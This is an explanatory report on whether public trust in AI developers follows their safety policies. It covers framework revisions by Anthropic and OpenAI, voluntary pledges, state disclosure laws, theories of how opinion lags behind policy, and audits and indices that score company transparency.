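# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims, and how closely and quickly it follows their policies

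## Safety claims, policies and trust: what is being compared

Safety claims are the public statements that companies building advanced AI systems make about how they limit the risks of those systems. They include published safety policies, test results released alongside new models and pledges signed with governments. A policy change is a dated revision of a company's commitments, which sometimes promises less than before, or a documented departure from them. Pollsters ask the public whether they trust these companies. Comparing the polls with the companies' claims and policy changes is a way to find out whether people's beliefs match what the companies do, and how long those beliefs take to adjust after a policy change.

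Most of the polling is American, and the results may not hold in other countries. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons are.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it handles catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the new version Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry, and described its published safety goals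 as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Because the promise changed on a known day, researchers can use this case to study who noticed the change and when, if ever, they began to trust Anthropic less or more.

A policy is easier to date than people's beliefs about it. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that appeared the same day, an Anthropic insider expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. The writer pointed out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and that earlier versions contained language about dropping key commitments if rival developers did not adopt similar ones. Still, it had been easy to think that Anthropic had bound itself to them. For anyone who believed this, the February news corrected an old mistake about how strict the promise was and also reported a new change.

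### Kinds of safety claim

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Usually, the company promises to add stricter safeguards if a model passes a set level of capability. Anthropic has such a framework, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

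Conditional promises are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic conceded in February that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. If the company cannot tell whether a model has reached a capability level, the public is unlikely to be able to tell whether the company kept its promise.

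Developers also publish the results of safety tests on particular models, often in a document known as a system card or model card. These reports are a form of disclosure, which is information a company publishes about its own systems, practices or failures, and which also includes notices about security incidents. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that further tests had put Astra over the critical threshold, the first of its models to reach it. According to OpenAI, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Readers learn from this that the model is dangerous, and also that the company looked for the danger, found it and published the result. It is not obvious which should count for more in judging OpenAI.

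Behaviour guidelines are a company's public description of how its models should act. Anthropic calls its guidelines for Claude a constitution. One of the goals the company listed in February is to have systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows the constitution, but this does not establish how closely Claude already does so.

Finally, governments collect promises from several companies at once. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a declaration in Paris with national leaders, including those of France and Canada. In the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of the most advanced models promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate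 and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, they agreed to put robust internal controls in place, to have an independent auditor assess them and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, so a new pledge can get news coverage without any change in policy.

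### What is voluntary and what the law requires

Joint pledges remain voluntary. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and its text left open turning the steps into law later. Earlier pledges show why outsiders find them hard to use as evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and found that they were designed without a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them, or to tell the public. Because voluntary measures carry no penalties, a company can sign one and appear to be acting without changing anything.

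Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI developers to publish safety frameworks and test reports. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, for which a system card is enough. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

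California's law lists ten topics that a framework must address, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but the company still decides what to promise on each. A company can therefore weaken its framework publicly, though it can't lawfully break it quietly. This helps anyone studying trust, because the largest developers now publish a text and a reason when they change their policies.

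Other disclosures under SB 53 do not help the public judge a particular company. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. The summary may change readers' trust in the industry, but it will not identify the companies involved.

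New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's own law takes effect at the start of the same year and adds independent audits. New York requires every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but only large developers must publish a framework, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is modest for large developers, since by definition they take in more than $500 million a year. Anthropic also counts the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the rules that have begun to require published frameworks. SB 53 does not require developers to publish behaviour guidelines, so a document like Claude's constitution is still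 a voluntary claim in California.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's expectation that a company will do what it says or act responsibly, as measured by a survey question. Trustworthiness is how far the company deserves that expectation. The two can differ, because a company's reputation may not match its conduct. A rise in trust is therefore good news only if the company has earned it, and a fall in trust after a company weakens its policy may mean that people are paying attention. The California legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from more access to information. Whether it would depends on what the information shows, since accurate news about an untrustworthy company ought to reduce trust in it.

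Nobody can observe trustworthiness or trust directly. Researchers approximate trustworthiness by checking what companies publish and do against what they promised, and some turn the results into scores. They measure trust with questionnaires. Dreksler and colleagues describe trust as a construct, an abstract characteristic that researchers assess through questions about, for example, a person's confidence in someone else's reliability, integrity or competence.

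Organisational researchers often use a scheme that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995, in which people decide whether to trust another party by judging its ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in the relevant area, which for an AI developer includes finding and containing dangerous capabilities in its models. Integrity is holding to principles that the person judging finds acceptable, which includes keeping one's word. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the people affected, apart from any profit motive.

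One event can push these judgements in different directions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called the delay substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers will take the delay as a sign of benevolence. A doubter could point out that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the same day. Someone else might question the company's ability and ask why the safeguards were not ready, although Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. If a pollster asks these people only how much they trust Anthropic, the answers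 will not show their reasons.

### Level, ranking and movement

Trust in AI companies raises three separate questions: how high it is, whether it ranks the companies correctly, and whether it changes when their policies change. Suppose 40% of people trust company A and 30% trust company B, and A has the better safeguards, so the public ranks them correctly. A then drops half of its safeguards, and a year later the figures are still 40% and 30%. If A's conduct is still slightly better than B's, the ranking is still correct, but trust has not responded to the change. People may have preferred A all along because they had heard of it.

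The third question is about tracking, the degree to which public trust moves in the same direction as a company's policies and in proportion to the change. Direction is easier to judge than proportion, because researchers have no agreed unit for the size of a policy change. It is therefore seldom clear whether a five-point drop in trust is too large or too small. Awareness, the share of people who have heard of a company, a policy or an event, also limits tracking, since people cannot respond to a revision they do not know about. Trust can also move for reasons unrelated to safety policy. AP described bipartisan opposition to data centres in communities across the United States, and a person angry about a data centre may well tell a pollster that they distrust the company that uses it.

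### Surveys and the two lags

A representative survey estimates a whole population's opinion from the answers of perhaps a thousand people, selected or weighted to resemble that population in age, sex, education and so on. Another thousand people would have answered slightly differently, and the margin of error is the difference to expect from chance alone. For a simple random sample of 1,000 with opinion evenly split, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin does not cover errors from the wording or order of the questions, or from a sample that misses some kinds of people. Dreksler and colleagues list these errors among the main reasons for caution. Many pollsters report net trust, the share who trust a company minus the share who distrust it, in percentage points.

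Two delays separate a policy change from a published survey result. The adjustment lag is the time from the policy change to the change in what people believe. The measurement lag is the time from the change in belief to the publication of a survey that shows it. For example, a hypothetical American reads on 10 March about Anthropic's policy rewrite of 24 February 2026 and trusts the company less from then on. A pollster interviews her during fieldwork from 20 to 23 March and publishes the results on 15 April. Her adjustment lag is 14 days and the measurement lag is 36. Someone who knew only the dates of the rewrite and the publication would conclude that she took seven weeks to react.

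Either lag can be much longer. The adjustment lag includes any time before outsiders could have known about a change. For example, Anthropic internally updated its policy on reporting violations of the framework in February 2026 but did not post the update publicly until 24 March. As for measurement, the review by Dreksler and colleagues came out on 22 January 2025 but drew on a database of survey questions that stopped at 2023, so that part of its evidence was already more than a year old. Policies also keep changing between polls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and a pollster who asked about the company only in early February and August could not separate the effects of the revisions in between.

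## How beliefs could follow policies in theory

A policy change can alter public trust only after several steps. The company publishes the change, and journalists or other commentators report it. Members of the public then notice the report, understand what changed, believe the report and connect the change with the right company. If any step fails, trust stays the same or changes for the wrong reason.

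### From publication to belief

A company can publish a change in a document that hardly anyone outside the field will read. On 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. What the public learned from the card depended on what reporters took from it.

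*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a mathematical model with two kinds of media outlet. Reliable outlets investigate whether a developer follows safety practices and pass the cost on to their audience. Unreliable outlets recommend products at random without investigating. People who rely on unreliable outlets could change their minds about a developer repeatedly without learning anything about its conduct.

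The later steps depend on the audience. A reader who sees that a company has "updated" its safety policy may suppose that the policy got stricter. Another may understand from a news story that it got weaker but not believe it because she distrusts the newspaper. Someone who has only used ChatGPT may remember that some AI company dropped a promise and hold it against OpenAI, and polls would then show falling trust in OpenAI even though its policy had not changed.

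### The arithmetic of awareness

A simple formula links these steps to a poll result:

change in average trust = share who hear of the change × average change among those who hear

The share of people who hear about a policy change depends on whether it is published, reported and noticed. How much their trust changes depends on whether they understand it, believe it and attribute it to the company. Suppose 10% of adults hear that a company has weakened its policy, and the proportion of them who trust the company drops from 50% to 30%. If no one else's trust changes, trust across all adults falls by 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, which is less than the three-point margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people.

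The formula assumes that people who hear nothing do not change their minds, and it leaves out everything else that happened in the meantime. The average can also hide opposite reactions. If trust falls by 30 points among half of those who hear and rises by 10 among the other half, because they admire the company for being frank, the average fall is 10 points and trust among the whole public falls by one point.

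Awareness also takes time to spread. Suppose 40% of adults will eventually hear of the change, a quarter of those still due to hear do so each month, and trust among them falls by 20 points as soon as they hear.

| Months after the change | Share who have heard | Change in average trust (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | −2.0 |
| 2 | 17.5% | −3.5 |
| 3 | 23.1% | −4.6 |
| 6 | 32.9% | −6.6 |
| 12 | 38.7% | −7.7 |

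Average trust eventually falls by 8 points, and half of that fall happens within about two and a half months. Everyone in this example reacts as soon as they hear the news, so the adjustment lag comes entirely from the time the news takes to reach them.

Real news often gets heavy coverage for a few days and then very little. If coverage of this change stopped after the first month, average trust would stay 2 points down. A poll at the end of that month would give the same result whether or not coverage continued, so it could not show whether the public was still adjusting slowly or had finished.

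### Rational ignorance

An old argument gives reason to expect few people to hear about a policy. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) reasoned that people gather information only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by working out which party is better, however much is at stake. Most voters therefore sensibly rely on what Downs called "free" information, such as small talk with friends and the radio in the car.

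The argument applies fairly well to AI companies. A member of the public who studies a safety framework cannot change it. She can cancel her subscription, but one lost customer will not alter how a company handles catastrophic risk. If enough customers did force an improvement, she would benefit whether or not she had read anything. Staying uninformed is therefore reasonable for each person, though bad for the public as a whole. Downs called such benefits indivisible and concluded that everyone leaves the work to others and it does not get done.

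He allowed for exceptions, including people who enjoy being well informed and people who want to influence others or lobby the government. Most readers of safety frameworks probably belong to these groups.

Everyone else needs a shortcut. In Downs's theory, voters use party ideologies, because comparing two ideologies takes much less time than comparing two sets of policies. People judging an AI company might use its brand, or what politicians from their own party say about it. If so, trust will hardly move when a policy changes, and may move a lot when a prominent politician attacks the company. A poll taken after both events could make the effect of the attack look like a response to the safety policy.

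Downs also gave reasons why a shortcut cannot drift too far from the facts. A party that suddenly abandons its ideology convinces voters that it is unreliable, and voters judge parties more by their record than by their promises. By the same logic, a company known for caution has more to lose from a conspicuous reversal than one that never claimed to be cautious, so it also has a motive to keep the reversal quiet. Downs expected persuaders to supply only the facts that help their side, so companies will advertise new safeguards and say little about the ones they drop. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, but news outlets don't have to cover them.

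### The public as a thermostat

Rational ignorance suggests that people will miss most policy changes. On some subjects, though, there is good evidence that the public notices. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared Americans' views on federal spending with what Congress actually appropriated. He assumed that the public has some preferred level of policy, P*, and that the demand for more, R, is the gap between that level and the actual policy, P:

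R = P* − P, and therefore ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

When spending rises and preferences stay the same, fewer people should ask for more spending. The public works like a thermostat, which signals for more heat until the room is warm enough.

Wlezien measured R with a survey question that asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on something. He subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little". From 1977 to 1991, a 1% rise in real defence appropriations was associated with a fall of about 2.7 points in this measure, after he allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, but it barely changed when he left out the years of the largest increases.

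The response was also fast. Most of it already appeared in polls taken in December, just after the appropriations decisions and well before the February-to-April survey that Wlezien mainly relied on. People were reacting to the decisions themselves, before the money had been spent. Public opinion can therefore adjust to a prominent policy within weeks.

Results for other kinds of spending were much weaker. Wlezien found a reliable response to a programme's own budget for only one of five social programmes, welfare. People did respond to the total for all five, but only by about 0.18 points for each 1% change, a fifteenth of the figure for defence. He found little or no response on crime, foreign aid and space. He argued that the public can respond only where policy is clear and the news media regularly carry information about it. He also thought people were more likely to take their cue from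 a party where such information was scarce, which is close to Downs's view.

Later work supports the role of news. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and the political scientist Stuart Soroka reported that newspaper and television coverage is a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds, including people who are not especially well informed. Most of the early research was American, and in a paper based on a 2003 seminar, Wlezien and Soroka set out to test whether the same pattern appears in other countries.

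Safety policies lack most of the features that made defence spending easy to follow. A defence budget is a single number that changes every year, whereas a safety framework has no unit of measurement and companies can revise it at any time. Safety policies are more like the individual social programmes, where people picked up the general direction but missed the particulars. If that holds for AI, people might gather that AI companies are loosening their rules without knowing which companies. Trust would then fall across the industry, even in companies that had kept their safeguards.

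The thermostatic model describes what people want done, which is different from how much they trust a company. After a company weakens its safeguards, the model most directly predicts that more people will say that developers do too little about safety or that the government should regulate them more. A poll that asked only about trust in the company could miss a large public reaction.

### Losing trust and gaining it

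The formula above treats good and bad news alike, but people may respond more strongly to bad news. Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, negative events had a much greater effect on people's reported trust than positive ones. He and others have pointed out that bad events are more visible, get more coverage and tend to seem more credible.

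Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), however, reports evidence from two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, that people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Established trust can persist through bad news, so a popular company may lose less trust than the asymmetry alone would suggest.

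If the asymmetry applies to AI companies, restoring a weakened policy will not fully restore trust. Suppose 20% of adults hear that a company has weakened its policy and their trust falls by 20 points on average, which lowers the overall figure by 4 points. The company then restores the old policy, but only 5% of adults hear about it, and their trust rises by 10 points on average. This raises the overall figure by half a point, leaving it 3.5 points lower than before the policy was weakened.

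This can be good reasoning, though it may look like prejudice, because a broken promise can be much stronger evidence than a kept one. Suppose careful companies keep 99% of their promises and careless ones keep 80%, and someone thinks a particular company is equally likely to be either. If she learns that it kept a promise, the probability that it is careful rises only from 50% to 55%, because careless companies keep most of their promises too. If she learns that it broke one, the probability falls to 5%.

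An openly announced policy revision is harder to classify, particularly when the company had reserved the right to make it, and it is less vivid than an accident. Slovic's principle therefore gives more reason to expect a sharp fall in trust after a security incident than after a change in a policy's wording.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) helps assess how much trust the promise deserved to begin with, because it shows when an outsider can learn something from what a person or company chooses to display. Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell which applicants are more productive. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer, and more productive applicants are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive applicant y/2.

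The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not study if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive will study if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the two groups because it is less of a burden for the more productive applicants, although in this example it makes nobody more productive. If the burden were the same for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

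A careful and a careless AI developer both want public trust, much as job applicants want a high wage. Either can easily make a general promise to be responsible, so both will, and readers cannot tell them apart. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Regular audits by outsiders who publish what they find can help readers tell the two apart, because a careless developer has more to fear from them. On this view, the public should care a good deal if a company stops its audits but very little if it rewrites its general promises. People who get their news from headlines may not be able to tell which has happened.

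Reputation can also make a promise costly to break. Spence observed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, but that more prominent participants can. AI developers publish policies and test reports repeatedly, so they have a reputation to protect. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses the term "tying hands" for public commitments that are costly to abandon, such as promises to test AI models. It distinguishes these from sunk costs, such as money already invested in testing facilities; installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification; and reducible costs, which a company can recover over time, such as investment in more interpretable models.

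*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 commentary, says that Anthropic's earlier commitments had been softly binding, and that it had been good for safety that the company treated breaking them as a serious matter. After the February rewrite, it says, there were "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders could choose whether to trust the company's leaders. Anyone who had given the earlier commitments weight because they seemed softly binding had grounds to trust the company less in February, even before it did anything differently.

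Reputation may be too weak a restraint when the stakes are high. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not abuse very powerful AI. It concludes that tying hands is probably not credible on its own, because the gains from breaking the promise could be enormous and a dominant state might stop caring what others think. The argument is about states, but a company close to a decisive lead over its rivals could face a similar temptation.

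*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking beyond stated commitments to the signals organisations give off in their ordinary business. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release might be such a signal, because the company gave up sales. But a careless company might also give up sales for the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell.

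### The sceptic, and what a sceptic gives up

The best defence of a public that does not react to a policy change is that it may have regarded the original policy as cheap talk. Suppose a company promises to halt development under certain conditions. If one person thinks there is a 90% chance that it would halt and another thinks the chance is 10%, the first loses nine times as much expected protection as the second when the company withdraws the promise. Someone who gave the promise no weight has nothing to revise, so she can consistently give a pollster the same answer as before.

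Survey researchers can tell this sceptic from a person who never heard the news because the sceptic knows about the change and her trust was low before it. If trust is high and stays high while few people know of the change, ignorance is the better explanation. A single trust question asked after the change is not enough to tell the two apart.

But a sceptic who ignores every withdrawn promise will also ignore every improvement, which affects companies' incentives. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI developers, and defines trust as checking less often. In its main example, which has ten rounds, a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product. Safe development costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe development is 0.1. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

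| What users do | Developer's payoff if safe | Developer's payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | −0.5 | 0 |
| Adopt, check every round, leave if the product is unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 |

In this model, unsafe development pays better when users trust everyone or no one. Safe development pays better only when users check and act on what they find, because an unsafe developer then earns money only in the first round. A penalty larger than the cost of safety would make safe development pay better when users always adopt, but not when they never adopt, because a developer pays the penalty only when someone adopts its product.

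For beliefs to follow policies, checking on developers has to take users little effort. When Bashir and colleagues simulated the model with checks that reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers quickly became safe. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, the population cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again. When each check reduced it by 1, a quarter of what a user gains from a safe product, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and in the end hardly anyone adopted the technology. Checking a developer by reading a 244-page system card takes a lot of time.

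The model equates distrust with refusing to use the product, but people often use products from companies they distrust. Their scepticism then harms the company only if it has some other effect, such as demands for regulation.

A sceptic could instead rely on someone else's checks. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. When enforcement was cheap, this conditional trust led to effective regulation and safe development. When enforcement cost the regulator more than it gained from adoption, conditional trust was not enough. Where trust never formed, regulators had no reason to enforce the rules and developers ignored them. The expensive case is realistic because, as Alalawi and colleagues note, anyone who evaluates the most advanced models has to compete with the developers for computing power and expert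 staff.

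## What the companies did: audits of policies and disclosures

Testing whether trust follows companies' conduct requires a dated record of that conduct, and several outside groups keep one. Some compare what a company has published with what it promised. Others score how much it discloses, ask experts to grade it, or compare successive versions of its safety framework line by line. Nearly all of these groups work from documents the companies wrote, so their records are only indirect evidence of whether the companies are trustworthy.

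### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These ranged from testing models before release to protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The administration set up no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang and colleagues later built one. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each company on each one, making 480 judgements. As evidence, they accepted only what the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, policies and technical reports.

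Two of the researchers each made every judgement separately. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so small gaps between companies mean little.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50% each), Palantir (47%), Cohere (43%), Scale AI (40%), and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI (37% each). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Wang and colleagues give lower totals for Palantir and Scale AI in one passage, but only the figures above produce their average.

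Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 23%. The paper's abstract gives 17%, which would be the average if Palantir met none of the three indicators instead of all of them. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero in that area. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

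A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. It does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on them. Companies also have a reasonable motive for not publishing details of their weight security, since these might help an attacker. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could disclose more. They recommend that future pledges require a progress report, for example six months after signing.

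The method can also be too generous. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no such products and met the indicators automatically. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

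### Transparency over three editions

The White House study took one measurement, so it cannot show change, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index has taken three. The index scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Developers get one point for each kind of information they disclose, up to 100. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index is meant to show whether the industry becomes more or less transparent over time, and which developers do.

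| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven, public documents for six | 41 | 95 |

The average scores are a poor guide to companies' behaviour because the method changed twice. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, in which they disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators each. This accounts for much of the rise in the average. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. These two changes account for some of the fall in the average from 58 to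 41.

The index has scored six companies in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2023 Meta ranked first and OpenAI second. In 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs rose from second to last to first. The ranking is better evidence than the scores because all six companies faced the same questions in any given year. Harder questions alone would not explain the change in order, although new questions can suit some companies better than others. Between the last two editions, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI's fell by 14 points, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

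Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes some of the conduct behind the scores. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments. A well-informed public could have noticed these departures from past practice at the time.

The scores partly reflect companies' willingness to report, since those that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored considerably higher than the others. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled its entry. The index also covers many topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as water use and data workers' pay. This may be why OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments but fifth out of six on the index a year later. The two studies share a scoring method and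 two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so the gap is more likely due to the different questions and dates than to differences in how the researchers graded.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what happens after release. This non-profit, which brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations. It judged progress on four practices, separately for the leading organisations and for the rest of the field:

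- On sharing information about how people use the models, the leaders had made significant progress. The report rates the rest as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.
- On research into effects on society, and on sharing user feedback, both groups had made moderate progress.
- On reporting incidents and policy violations, progress was moderate among the leaders and limited elsewhere.

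The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still cannot tell how common serious incidents and other harms are. Partnership on AI also warned that voluntary pledges and new laws increasingly direct information to private channels. If only regulators see that information, people cannot adjust their trust in response to it.

### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issues report cards on AI companies twice a year. Its staff use public documents, press investigations and a questionnaire to the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. The latest edition, *AI Safety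 Index* (2026), appeared in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. This was the first edition for which xAI did not answer.

The table compares it with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The overall score runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
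|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Between the two editions, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its overall score fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose. That grade covers the whole document, and the reviewers still found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, with provisions for outside review. Anyone who compared a poll only with these scores would miss a policy change that should have affected trust.

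A small change in score can also change a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which took it across the 2.3 cutoff from a C+ to a C in the main table, though one passage of the report still gives it a C+. A change this small may mean nothing, because the panel gained a member between editions and the institute added two indicators. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

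The panel's written findings are more useful here than its numbers. The panel wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that the same four had reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened pledges on 7 July, 133 days after Anthropic's revision. People who follow company policies only through such summaries may already be months behind when they are polled.

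### What other large companies disclose

Most companies that use AI do not develop advanced models, and they publish much less about AI than the companies that do. Between March and August 2026, researchers at Just Capital, a non-profit that ranks American companies on public priorities, read company materials and news reports to check whether 1,002 of the largest companies based in the United States made each of nine kinds of disclosure. They reported in *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) that 498 companies disclosed none of the nine, 244 disclosed one, and only Salesforce disclosed all nine. The most common disclosure was board oversight of AI, made by 26% of companies, while 14% had a policy that mentioned human oversight and 10% had one on preventing harm. Among technology companies, 31% disclosed none of the nine.

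Just Capital deliberately set a low bar, and a company can earn a point for disclosing bad news, since one of the nine points is for publicly attributing job cuts to AI. The total reflects how much a company discloses but shows very little about how safe its systems are.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined whether the world's largest listed companies name any AI risks. They gathered 539 documents for the 100 largest companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and checked them against a list of 24 risks. A language model did the first sorting and people reviewed every result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus 8 points.

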